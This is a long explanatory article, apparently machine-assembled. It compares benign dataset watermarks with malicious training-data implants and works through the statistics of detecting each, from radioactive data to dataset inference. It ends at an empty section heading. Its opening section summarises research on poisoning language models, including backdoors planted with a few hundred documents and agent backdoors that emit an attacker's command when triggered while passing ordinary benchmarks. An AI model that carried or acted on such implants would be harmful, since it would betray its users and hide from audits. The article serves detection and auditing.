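# What benign data watermarking reveals about detecting deliberate training-data implants

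## What a benign mark and a malicious implant have in common

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model acquires a property the poisoner chose. The poisoner never has to touch the model itself. Data watermarking uses the same method for a harmless purpose. The owner of a dataset changes it slightly so that any model trained on it carries a trace the owner can later test for. Security researchers mostly study poisoning as an attack, but researchers on copyright and data ownership use it to test whether a model was trained on particular data, and they have published detection and false alarm rates. Those rates may help an auditor, who examines a model trained by someone else without knowing whether anybody has hidden something in it.

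An implant, whether benign or malicious, is content deliberately placed in training data so that the trained model acquires a property the implant's author chose. A data watermark, or "mark", is a harmless implant that lets its author test later whether a model was trained on the data. A clean model is one trained without the implant in question.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples it receives. The ordinary procedure does not separate honest examples from planted ones. In the first stage, called pretraining, the large language models behind chatbots learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting harmful examples, known as poisoning, has also happened outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks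 from the US standards agency NIST, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than 24 hours in 2016, and campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mistrain its spam filter.

A backdoor is an implant whose behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. BadNets (2017), the first published example, added a small patch to some of the training images of a classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) and changed the labels of those images to a chosen category. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that category. Later "clean-label" versions typically need more altered examples, but they leave the labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

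A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text.

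Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor more harmful than one that produces gibberish. It makes agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer, produce an attacker's command when a request contains a trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining text, at a rate of 0.1%, and used clean data in the later stages of training. They then gave their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each test request containing an everyday kind of trigger. It produced the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of these requests, and never did so on a standard set of requests without the trigger. Its average score on general benchmarks was 58.5%, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model, so a test of ordinary skills would not have revealed the backdoor.

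### The same route in an owner's hands

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a growing practice of "data poisoning for good". Some of this poisoning is used to spoil a dataset for unauthorised training or to protect artists' work from image generators, whereas a mark is meant only to leave evidence.

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) gives a clear case, in which Alice owns a dataset and Bob trains a model on it. Alice makes several images of pure random noise and assigns each a random label. These pairs are her key, the secret random choice that defines a mark. She keeps them out of the dataset and makes small changes to 0.1% of her real images, leaving their labels alone. Using her own model as a stand-in for Bob's, she looks for changes that make a training step on the altered images move the weights in nearly the same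 direction as a step on the key would. Bob then trains in the usual way. His training data doesn't include the noise images, but when Alice later sends them to his model, it tends to return her labels.

Gradient matching, the technique for choosing the alterations, comes from the literature on attacks. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, an attack of this type changes how a model treats legitimate inputs, while the mark changes how it treats random patterns that nobody else has a reason to submit.

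The two uses are even more alike in text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a single method as both a backdoor and a way to prove that someone used a dataset. Its key is a secret prompt and a secret response, both strings of random tokens, neither of which appears in the training text. A model learned the pairing when less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, with no significant loss on benchmarks. The responses in the main experiments were only one or five tokens long, so it is still unclear whether such an indirect method could implant an elaborate behaviour like the one Hu and colleagues planted.

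In an older, related method, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020, *Radioactive data*) shifted images slightly towards a secret direction in the space where a classifier represents them. They remark that this direction is similar to a backdoor's trigger, but they also keep the images' labels correct and calculate how likely the result would be by chance.

### How an owner tests for a mark

That calculation is a hypothesis test. The tester assumes the model is clean (the null hypothesis), works out how a clean model would behave, and compares the observed behaviour with that. The p-value is the probability that a clean model would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

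Take Alice's noise images. Suppose she has 10 of them, the classifier knows 1,000 categories, and for each image she looks at the model's ten best guesses. She drew her labels at random, so a clean model has a chance of 10 in 1,000, or 1%, of including her label for any one image. Say that it includes her label for three of the ten. The probability of three or more such hits from a clean model is

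$$p = \sum_{z=3}^{10} \binom{10}{z}\,(0.01)^{z}\,(0.99)^{10-z} \approx 0.0001,$$

about one in 9,000. Two or more hits would give 0.004, and one or more would give 0.096.

Suppose Alice flags every model with a p-value of 0.05 or less, which here means two or more hits. Her false positive rate, the share of clean models that the test flags, is then 0.4%. (It is well below 5% because hits come in whole numbers.) The detection rate, the share of marked models that the test flags, can't be calculated from clean models because it depends on how strongly the model learned the mark. If a marked model returned her label 40% of the time, a figure invented for this example, the rule would catch 95% of marked models. Requiring three hits would cut false positives to about 0.01% and detection to 83%. An extremely small p-value for one model, such as the 10<sup>-55</sup> that Bouaziz and colleagues reached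 with their secret prompts, is therefore strong evidence about that model, but it doesn't show how many other marked models the same test would miss.

The sum works only because Alice drew the key at random and Bob's model, if clean, had no connection with the draw. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) applies the idea to text, with a secret selection of word pairs as the key. A clean model's outputs don't depend on which pairs the owner selected, so the selected pairs should occur together no differently from the rest. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler version in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. A news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later the publisher compares the model's loss on the true number (a low loss means that the model predicts the text well) with its loss on every other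 number the publisher might have drawn. If the publisher flags a model when the true number's loss is among the *k* lowest of *N* candidates, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*, a bound that can be calculated without training a second, clean model. For the top thousand of a billion candidates, the rate is at most one in a million.

### What the tester can see

Tests also differ in how much access to the model they need, and three levels cover most cases. With weight access, the tester has the model's parameters. With score access, the tester sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, or its losses. With text-only access, the tester sees only the text the model generates. Each level includes the ones below it, since anyone with the weights can compute the scores and generate the text. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the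 weakest level to crash-testing a car and the strongest to crash-testing it and inspecting every component.

Much of the literature uses "white-box" for weight access and "black-box" for weaker kinds of access, but the second term is used inconsistently. Sablayrolles and colleagues call a test black-box when it reads the model's losses, which is score access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, would call that grey-box. Alice's ranked list of guesses falls between text access and score access. A detection rate from a "black-box" test may therefore rest on information that an outside examiner never gets.

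Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the most advanced models are often limited to queries and outputs, and get days rather than weeks for the work. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe a separate kind of access, called outside-the-box, which covers documents, code and training data. An auditor with the training data could search it for the planted examples. An auditor with only the finished model has to look for their effects.

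### Marks and malicious implants side by side

| | Mark | Malicious implant |
|---|---|---|
| Who inserts it | The owner of the dataset | An attacker who can get material into the training data |
| Who trains the model | Someone else, perhaps without permission | Usually a developer who does not know of the implant |
| Who holds the key | The owner, who is also the tester | The attacker, who knows the trigger; the auditor does not |
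| How large an effect is wanted | A slight shift that shows up over repeated queries, with no loss of accuracy | A definite behaviour when the trigger is present, and none without it |
| How much data is altered | 1% of images (Sablayrolles and colleagues); 0.1% of images (Bouaziz and colleagues); under 0.005% of tokens (Bouaziz and colleagues) | 0.1% of the training text, with some effect down to 0.0005% (Hu and colleagues); 250 documents (Souly and colleagues) |
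| Who wants it removed | A trainer who used the data without permission | The developer, the users and the auditor |

Benign marks and malicious implants can alter similar amounts of training data, so the amount altered does not distinguish them. The percentage altered is also a poor guide across models of different sizes, because Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data.

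The effects differ more. An owner can add up faint signals, as Alice does with three hits out of ten, and none of those hits needs to have consequences. An attacker wants the model to do something harmful, though even a weak effect can do damage. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of symbols as the trigger, their largest model produced the command for only 10.5% of requests within 32 attempts, but an attacker gets many attempts at a widely used agent.

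Whether the implant is benign or malicious, the trainer would like to remove it. Research on benign marks treats the trainer as the adversary, so *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for auditing dataset copyright, counts it in a mark's favour if the trainer cannot detect it beforehand or remove it afterwards. The same two properties make a malicious implant dangerous.

Some attackers train the model themselves, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records whether each attack involved this. These attackers control far more than a data owner does, so results on benign marks are a weaker guide to detecting their implants. Marks are not always harmless, either. Zhu and colleagues point out that an authorised user may unknowingly train on altered data, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large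 Language Models*, warn that a third party could exploit a mark built as a backdoor.

### Detection when nobody planted anything

Dataset inference, a method in the same literature, involves no poisoning. It tests whether a developer used a whole dataset by combining many weak guesses from membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Du and colleagues class dataset inference as "non-intrusive" because the owner alters nothing. It uses no implant or key, so it helps show how much a tester can learn about a model's training data when nobody has prepared the data for the test. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such tests can offer a trustworthy false positive rate, because the tests are not based on a random draw.

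### The auditor's question

Cen and Alur argue that an audit can take the form of a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis as a legal presumption and the threshold as a choice between two kinds of error. Alice can easily set up such a test because she knows which ten images to send and which ten labels to look for. An auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and does not know whether an implant exists. The auditor therefore has to search through many candidates, which makes it more likely that one will look like an implant by chance. Vassilev and colleagues also cite the difficulty that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

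Researchers have measured how little data must be altered to leave a detectable mark, how often their tests detect it, how rarely those tests wrongly flag a clean model, and how much further training the mark survives. They used the watermark's key to obtain most of those figures, so some may not hold for an auditor who doesn't have it.

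## Radioactive image data and how a mark passes into a model

The method that started this line of work applies to image classifiers, and its mathematics is simple enough to follow in full. Sablayrolles and colleagues called their marked images "radioactive", after the tracers that doctors follow through a patient's body. "Radioactivity" is now the general term for the measurable trace that marked training data leaves in a model.

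An ordinary image watermark leaves little trace in a trained classifier, because training tends to discard pixel patterns that don't help sort images into categories. Sablayrolles and colleagues tested ordinary watermarks as a comparison and detected them in the trained classifier, with a p-value of 0.001, but only after watermarking every image in the training set. They wanted a mark that would help a classifier sort images, so that training would keep it.

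### From a random direction to altered pixels

Their classifiers have two parts. The first, the feature extractor φ, turns an image *x* into a list of *d* numbers called features. In ResNet-18, the network they used most, *d* is 512, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. The second part, the last layer, holds one weight vector *w* of length *d* for each class and assigns the image to the class whose weight vector has the largest dot product with the features.

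The owner starts by drawing a random direction *u* in feature space for each class. These directions are the key. If she could edit features, she would simply add a small multiple of *u* to the features of every image she wanted to mark. She publishes images, however, so she has to find pixel changes that have the same effect. She takes a feature extractor of her own, φ<sub>0</sub>, and looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

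$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) = -\big(\phi_0(\tilde{x})-\phi_0(x)\big)^{\top}u \;+\; \lambda_1\lVert \tilde{x}-x\rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_2\lVert \phi_0(\tilde{x})-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The first term falls as the features move along *u*. The second grows as the pixels change, which keeps the alteration hard to see. The third grows as the features move in any direction, which discourages movement in directions other than *u* and keeps the image's features close to those typical of its class. Sablayrolles and colleagues set λ<sub>1</sub> to 0.0005 and λ<sub>2</sub> to 0.01, and limited the change in any colour value to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

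The owner searches by gradient descent on the pixels, much as one would to produce adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them). After each step she brings the image back within the limit of 10, and every ten steps she rounds it to whole pixel values. Trainers usually crop and resize their images at random (data augmentation), so she averages the loss over random crops to make the mark survive them. The finished images have a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels relative to the originals, or a typical error of about two colour levels. She leaves their labels unchanged.

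### Why training picks the mark up

Somebody else now trains a classifier on the data. When the last layer sees an image of a given class, ordinary training moves that class's weight vector towards the image's features, by an amount proportional to

$$(1-q)\,\big(\phi(x)+\alpha u\big),$$

where *q* is the probability that the classifier already gives to the correct class and α is the strength of the mark (zero for an unmarked image). Over many images, whatever the features of a class have in common accumulates in its weight vector, while the peculiarities of single images mostly cancel out. The marked images of a class have *u* in common, so the weight vector ends up tilted towards *u*.

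The tilt is small compared with what the classifier learns about the images. Sablayrolles and colleagues added the mark directly to the features, retrained only the last layer, and compared the new weight vectors with those of a clean classifier. Even with half of the data marked, their cosine similarity was 0.6 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). Because the tilt is small, the mark reduces accuracy only slightly. The tilt was larger for classes that were harder to classify, as the formula would suggest, because 1 − *q* stays larger for those classes.

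### Testing the weights

To test a model, the owner computes the cosine similarity *c* between each class's weight vector and the direction she drew for that class. If the model is clean, *u* had no influence on *w*, and *c* is simply the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one. In a space of many dimensions, two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, and the probability of a value of at least τ, for τ ≥ 0, is

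$$P(c\ge\tau)=\tfrac12\Big[1-I_{\tau^2}\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{d-1}{2}\big)\Big],$$

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function, which any statistics package can compute. The version of the paper published in 2020 gives an equivalent formula. In an earlier version Sablayrolles and colleagues printed *I* alone, which is the probability that the cosine lies between −τ and τ. That quantity rises with the cosine, so anyone who copies it will get a p-value near 1 for a heavily marked model.

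With *d* = 512, the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of 0.1 is then 2.3 standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of about 0.012. A cosine of 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.13, which is negligible evidence. A cosine of 0.2 gives about 0.0000025.

The owner has one such p-value per class, and she combines them by Fisher's method. She adds up their logarithms,

$$Z=-2\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln p_i ,$$

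and compares *Z* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*C* degrees of freedom, where *C* is the number of classes. This is the distribution *Z* follows for a clean model, because she drew the directions independently. The gain from combining can be enormous. Suppose that every class shows a cosine of 0.05, with its unremarkable p-value of 0.13. Ten such classes together give 0.004, and a hundred give roughly 10<sup>-16</sup>.

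There is one complication. The calculation so far assumes that the trainer kept the owner's feature extractor and trained only the last layer. A trainer who starts from scratch obtains a new extractor, φ<sub>t</sub>, and its 512 features need not correspond to the owner's. They may come in another order, for instance, or on another scale. The owner therefore runs a set of clean images through both extractors and finds, by least-squares regression, the matrix *M* that best predicts one set of features from the other:

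$$\min_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \phi_t(x)-M\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2 .$$

Since φ<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is then approximately *M*φ<sub>0</sub>(*x*), multiplying the model's weight vector by *M* expresses it in the owner's feature space, where she can compare it with *u*. The clean images contain no information about *u*, so the null distribution still holds. An auditor who doesn't have the directions would have to find them before computing a cosine.

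### Results on ImageNet

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran most of their tests on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the combined p-value, so −5 means a p-value of one in 100,000, and any value below −1.3 passes the usual 5% threshold. All the marks came from a ResNet-18, including those for the models with other architectures.

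| Model and training | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, last layer only | −38.0 | −138.2 | below −150 | below −150 | – |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | −4.9 | −12.6 | −48.8 | below −150 | – |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 | below −150 |
| DenseNet-121, from scratch | −5.4 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 | below −150 |
| VGG-16, from scratch | −2.1 | −4.5 | −13.0 | −33.3 | −106.6 |
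| ResNet-18, from scratch on Places205 | – | – | – | −3.3 | −8.1 |

The first row shows the easy case, in which the trainer uses the same features that the owner used to make the mark. This happens when someone downloads a public network and retrains its last layer. When 1% of the data is marked, training from scratch weakens the signal by 33 orders of magnitude, but the mark is still detectable.

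At that level, no single class needs to provide much evidence. The geometric mean of the p-values over the classes is about 0.37 for a clean model, and it only has to fall to about 0.32 to reach the combined figure of −4.9 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The owner can detect such a small shift because she knows all 1,000 directions and can combine 1,000 weak results.

The figures in the table come from training on random crops. When Sablayrolles and colleagues trained from scratch on a fixed central crop with 1% of the images marked, log₁₀ *p* was only −1.07 (*p* = 0.085), which is not significant at the 5% level. They suggested that random crops make the network treat each marked image as many different images, all of which point along *u*.

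A passive test, a form of membership inference that needs no mark, gave −1.5 at 1% of the data and −65.4 at 10%. At every share, the mark did better than the passive test when the model trained on random crops and worse when it trained on central crops. But the passive test relies on extra information, because the tester needs a large set of similar images known to be absent from the training data.

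Marking 1% of the data changed the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch by about 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the usual variation between training runs. Marking up to 10% changed it by less than 0.7 points. When only the last layer was retrained, marking lowered accuracy more, by 0.2 to 1.3 points depending on the share of marked data and the type of crop.

The results on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of scenes, are much weaker. With 10% of the images marked, the p-value was about 0.0005, compared with less than 10<sup>-150</sup> for the same share of ImageNet. Even with 50% marked, it was no smaller than about 10<sup>-11.6</sup>. The owner's feature extractor had trained only on ImageNet, so it was marking a different kind of image from those it had learned on. The test also had only 205 classes across which to combine results, and the experiment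 doesn't separate the two effects. In the ImageNet experiments, the owner effectively knew the whole training set. Someone whose pictures end up in a large scraped collection is probably closer to the Places205 case.

### Testing from losses alone

Sablayrolles and colleagues also proposed a test for owners who can see a model's output scores but not its weights. The owner compares the model's loss on her marked images with its loss on the unaltered originals, which she never published. If the loss is lower on the marked images, she concludes that the model trained on them.

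On ImageNet, this worked only when at least about 20% of the training data carried the mark. Below that share, the model did better on the originals. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, suggest this is because marked images are harder to classify than clean ones, so a model does well on them only if it has trained on them. When the marked share is small, the benefit of training on marked images may not make up for the added difficulty.

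The loss test also has no null distribution, so its result has no p-value. An owner who can obtain the model's full output probabilities can instead train a copy of the model and test the copy's weights, though detection is slightly weaker.

### A reproduction on smaller datasets

Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, repeated both tests on much smaller collections. They used CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes with 5,000 training images each, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 each. They also took subsets of 10, 30 and 50 classes from CIFAR-100, so the number of classes varied while each class kept 500 images. They used ResNet-18 networks both to make the marks and as the tested models.

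The two weight-test columns in the table below give the logarithm of the p-value, as before. The loss gap is the average loss on the originals minus the average loss on the marked versions, so a positive gap counts as detection.

| Dataset | Share marked | Weight test, original form | Loss gap | Weight test, marked images used for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 5,000 images each | 10% | −2.8 | 0.171 | −9.6 |
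| | 20% | −1.8 | 0.260 | −12.1 |
| 10 classes, 500 images each | 10% | −0.5 | 0.022 | −0.4 |
| | 20% | −0.2 | 0.023 | −0.9 |
| 30 classes, 500 images each | 10% | −0.4 | 0.048 | −3.2 |
| | 20% | −0.3 | 0.057 | −9.2 |
| 50 classes, 500 images each | 10% | −1.6 | 0.077 | −21.3 |
| | 20% | −5.8 | 0.172 | −26.2 |
| 100 classes, 500 images each | 10% | −4.9 | 0.277 | −72.1 |
| | 20% | −9.6 | 0.467 | −102.2 |

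The original weight test failed on the two smallest datasets, with p-values between 0.3 and 0.6. Tekgul and Asokan attribute this to having 30 classes or fewer, or 500 images per class or fewer. Both conditions seem necessary for failure, since in their results the test succeeded with 10 classes of 5,000 images and with 50 classes of 500. Fewer classes give Fisher's method fewer p-values to combine, which explains part of the pattern.

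The loss test detected the mark in all ten models, including the four where the published weight test failed. This is strange because anyone who holds the weights can compute every loss, so weight access can't be worse than score access. The mark had left a trace in those four models too, but the weight test missed it.

Tekgul and Asokan then improved the weight test by fitting the matrix *M* on the marked images instead of clean ones. With the same models and marks, the result for 100 classes at 10% went from −4.9 to −72.1, and the test also worked with 30 classes. It now failed only on the smallest dataset.

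A published detection rate measures one particular test, and a better test with the same access can detect far more. A model may therefore still hold a detectable mark when such a test finds nothing. The same caution applies to an auditor's tools, which researchers have had to design without knowing the key.

Tekgul and Asokan don't discuss a possible statistical problem with the improved test. The null distribution assumes that nothing in the comparison depends on *u* except *u* itself. However, the owner made the marked images by pushing their features along *u*, so a matrix fitted to those images may also depend on *u*. The very small p-values in the last column may therefore be less exact than they look, although the gain in detection is probably too large to be explained by this.

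### More training runs

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, ran the original weight test on 20 trained models per setting to measure how often it succeeds. They flagged a model when its p-value was below 0.05.

| Dataset | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
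| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

At this threshold the test would flag about one clean model in 20 by chance, so the first three CIFAR-10 results are hardly distinguishable from no detection. Even at 10% the test caught only a fifth of the marked models. Tekgul and Asokan's success on CIFAR-10 at the same share may have been partly luck, though the two groups trained their models differently.

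Huang and colleagues also tested the method with less knowledge of the labels. The owner normally needs to know which class the trainer will assign to each image, because each class has its own direction. When they used a single direction for all images, the test flagged no more than 2 of 20 models in any setting. A direction common to every class doesn't help a classifier tell the classes apart, so training is unlikely to preserve it. Rough groupings of classes worked better. With them, the test flagged 10 of 20 models on CIFAR-100 at 2%, compared with 14 with the exact labels.

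In another experiment, several owners marked separate tenths of CIFAR-100, and one model trained on the whole dataset. With one owner, the test succeeded every time. With two it succeeded in 38 of 40 attempts, with five in 64 of 100, and with ten in 90 of 200. One plausible reason is that each weight vector has to tilt towards several random directions at once, which leaves a smaller cosine with each. A model trained on web data might contain many such marks, which would make one another harder to find.

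EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reimplemented the original code as *radioactive-lab*. The project's notes say that the repository released with the paper does not work and that nobody has fully validated the replacement. However, Huang and colleagues built on the original repository, as did Tekgul and Asokan after modifying it.

### How few clean models anyone checked

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran their weight test on only two clean models, both public downloads, and got p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. Tekgul and Asokan tested the five clean networks they had used to make their marks and three other clean models with different architectures. The original test gave p-values from 0.12 to 0.67 on these eight models. Neither paper found a false positive, but they tested only ten clean models between them. Even if the true false positive rate were 25%, a sample of ten would contain no false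 positives about 6% of the time.

The small number of clean models matters less for the original weight test, because its false positive rate follows from the random draw of *u*. The clean models serve mainly to check for mistakes in the calculation or the code. The loss test has no such mathematical basis. Its threshold of zero separated the eight clean models from the ten marked ones in Tekgul and Asokan's experiments, but the smallest gap among the marked models was only 0.022, and eight clean models are too few to establish a low error rate. Only three of them provide a real test of the improved weight test. The other five were the networks used to make the marks, so the owner's feature extractor was the same as the model's. The choice of images for the alignment therefore made no difference, and the two versions of the test gave identical results.

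Testing on very few clean models is still common. *SpectralCanary* (2026) marks the training images of text-to-image generators with faint low-frequency patterns. In each setting, it compares one clean fine-tuned model with one marked model. It scores many generated images from both, so its false positive rates measure how much images from a single clean model vary, but not how much clean models differ from each other.

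### What later methods changed

Several successors removed the need for weight access. Huang and colleagues did so by adding a random draw to the comparison of losses, which had lacked one. The owner prepares two versions of each image, one with a small pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted. She tosses a coin to decide which version to publish and keeps the other private. Later she applies a membership inference score to the suspect model's answers on both. If the model never trained on her data, the coin toss could not have affected it, so the published version should score higher in about half of the pairs. If it scores higher much more often, she can conclude that the model trained on her data. She can check the pairs in random order and stop once she has enough evidence, at a false positive rate she fixes in advance.

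With the limit set at 5%, and using only predicted labels, the test detected all 20 models on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet when 1% of the data was marked. CIFAR-10 was again harder, with 8 of 20 models detected when 1% of the data was marked and 19 of 20 when 5% was. The test flagged none of the 20 models trained without the published data. The owner needs neither the weights nor the trainer's labels, but she may have to send the model between a hundred and tens of thousands of queries.

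*Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) objects that 1% to 10% of a training set is far more than most people contribute to a scraped collection. It tested the coin-toss method on CIFAR-100 and concluded that auditing much smaller shares remains a major challenge. A follow-up, *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2025), audits single images instead of whole datasets.

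Bouaziz and colleagues also replaced the weight test, using noise images as keys. Their method worked on ImageNet with a tenth of the smallest share of marked images that Sablayrolles and colleagues tried. Detection confidence was lower when the trainer's architecture or augmentation differed from the owner's. The reported p-values combine results from four separately trained models by Fisher's method, so they are lower than an owner would typically get from a single suspect model. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the noise-image method to sound recordings, altering about 1% of the data.

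*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) marks only a small number of images that are hard for a classifier. This choice fits the earlier finding that weight vectors tilt furthest in difficult classes.

Passing a mark into an image generator has proved less straightforward than passing one into a classifier. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) asked whether a watermark in one model's generated images passes into a second model trained on them. Existing watermarks did not pass into diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Some disappeared when the second model compressed its training images into its internal representation, and others were lost among the noise added during training. Meintz and colleagues then designed a watermark for autoregressive generators, which build an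 image piece by piece as a language model builds text, and it did pass into the second model.

*BitMark* (2025) reports that a mark in an autoregressive generator's images remained reliably detectable after fine-tuning either the same generator or a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, on those images. Whether diffusion models lose a mark therefore seems to depend on the type of mark. The experiments used fine-tuning because full training would have cost too much, so they don't directly test whether the mark would survive among a large generator's full training data.

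*RaMark* (2026) extends the idea to tables of continuous numbers. The owner looks for the mark in new data that a retrained generator produces, without examining the model itself.

A survey of protective image alterations, *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), describes claims based on radioactive data as probabilistic and sensitive to later changes in the model. It also points out that images on the web get copied, so a trainer may pick up marked pictures from a public collection without ever touching the owner's dataset. The test can then correctly detect that a model was trained on marked images, but even a smaller p-value wouldn't show how the trainer got them.

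## Dataset inference, a test for data that carries no mark

Dataset inference works on data that carries no mark. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot developed it in *Dataset Inference* (2021) for disputes over stolen models, in which a company suspects that a rival copied its image classifier or trained a new one on its private images. The method relies on the fact that a model usually behaves a little differently on its training examples than on other examples of the same kind.

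### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, separated by decision boundaries. Training tends to move these boundaries away from the training images, so images outside the training set lie closer to a boundary on average. Maini and colleagues call the distance from an image to the boundary the prediction margin, and they measure it in two ways.

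MinGD needs the model's weights. For each class, it uses gradient descent to look for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier choose that class. With ten classes and three definitions of distance, the owner gets 30 numbers per image. Blind Walk needs only the predicted labels. It picks a random direction, moves the image step by step in that direction until the label changes, and records the distance. Ten walks with each of three kinds of random noise also give 30 numbers per image. Testing 100 images this way takes fewer than 30,000 queries.

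The owner then trains a small neural network, the regressor, to turn the 30 numbers into a single score. She trains it on measurements from her own model because she knows which images that model was trained on. The regressor learns to give low scores to her private training images and high scores to public images that the model was not trained on. Finally, she measures the suspect model's margins on equal numbers of private and public images, converts them into scores, and compares the two averages with a t-test. The test gives a p-value, the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. If the p-value is low enough, she concludes that the suspect model derives from her data.

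With only ten private images from CIFAR-10, Blind Walk gave a p-value of about 10<sup>-10</sup> for a model with a different architecture trained on the owner's data, 10<sup>-27</sup> for a fine-tuned copy of the owner's model, and 0.675 for an independent control model. Copies made by querying the owner's model were harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, their p-values were about 0.1 with ten images.

MinGD gave weaker results than Blind Walk for most of the stolen models, even though it uses their weights. Maini and colleagues suggest that MinGD's gradient search is numerically unstable. They also point out that it searches for the nearest boundary, whereas random walks measure the typical distance.

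### Why many examples succeed where one fails

Maini and colleagues explain the benefit of combining examples with a simple linear classifier. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The first group is *y* times a fixed vector *u*, so it reveals the label. The second group, ξ, consists of *D* random numbers with variance σ² that have nothing to do with the label. After one pass over *m* training examples, the classifier's weights are *mu* for the first group and the sum of all the *y<sub>i</sub>*ξ<sub>i</sub> for the second. The margin of an example is then

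$$y f(x) = m\lVert u\rVert^2 + y\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\xi_i\cdot\xi .$$

If the example was in the training set, one term of the sum is the product of its noise with itself, which averages *D*σ². The other terms average zero, so the margin is larger for training examples by *D*σ² on average. But those other terms also make the margin of any single example vary, with a standard deviation of about √(*mD*) σ². The gap is therefore only √(*D*/*m*) standard deviations, or 0.13 in the paper's example, which has 50,000 training examples and 900 noise features. A guess about one example is then right with a probability of 0.526, barely better than chance.

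Averaging over many examples reduces the scatter and leaves the gap as it was. If the owner compares *k* private examples with *k* public ones, and puts her threshold halfway between the two expected results, she is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{kD}{2m}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When she uses all 50,000 private examples, the probability of an error is about 10<sup>-26</sup>.

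The near certainty depends on using so many examples. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, derived the version of the formula that includes *k* and showed that the false positive rate stays high unless the owner uses a large share of her data. In the example above, ten examples would give the right answer only 56% of the time, and reaching a 1% error rate would take about 2,400. The linear argument therefore can't explain p-values of 10<sup>-10</sup> from ten images. Either deep networks memorise their training images far more strongly than the linear classifier does, or the test also responds to something other than memorisation.

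The calculation also assumes that the private and public examples come from the same distribution, and so are interchangeable apart from their role in training. If they differ in some other way that affects the margin, averaging makes that difference more significant too.

### An independent model flagged as stolen

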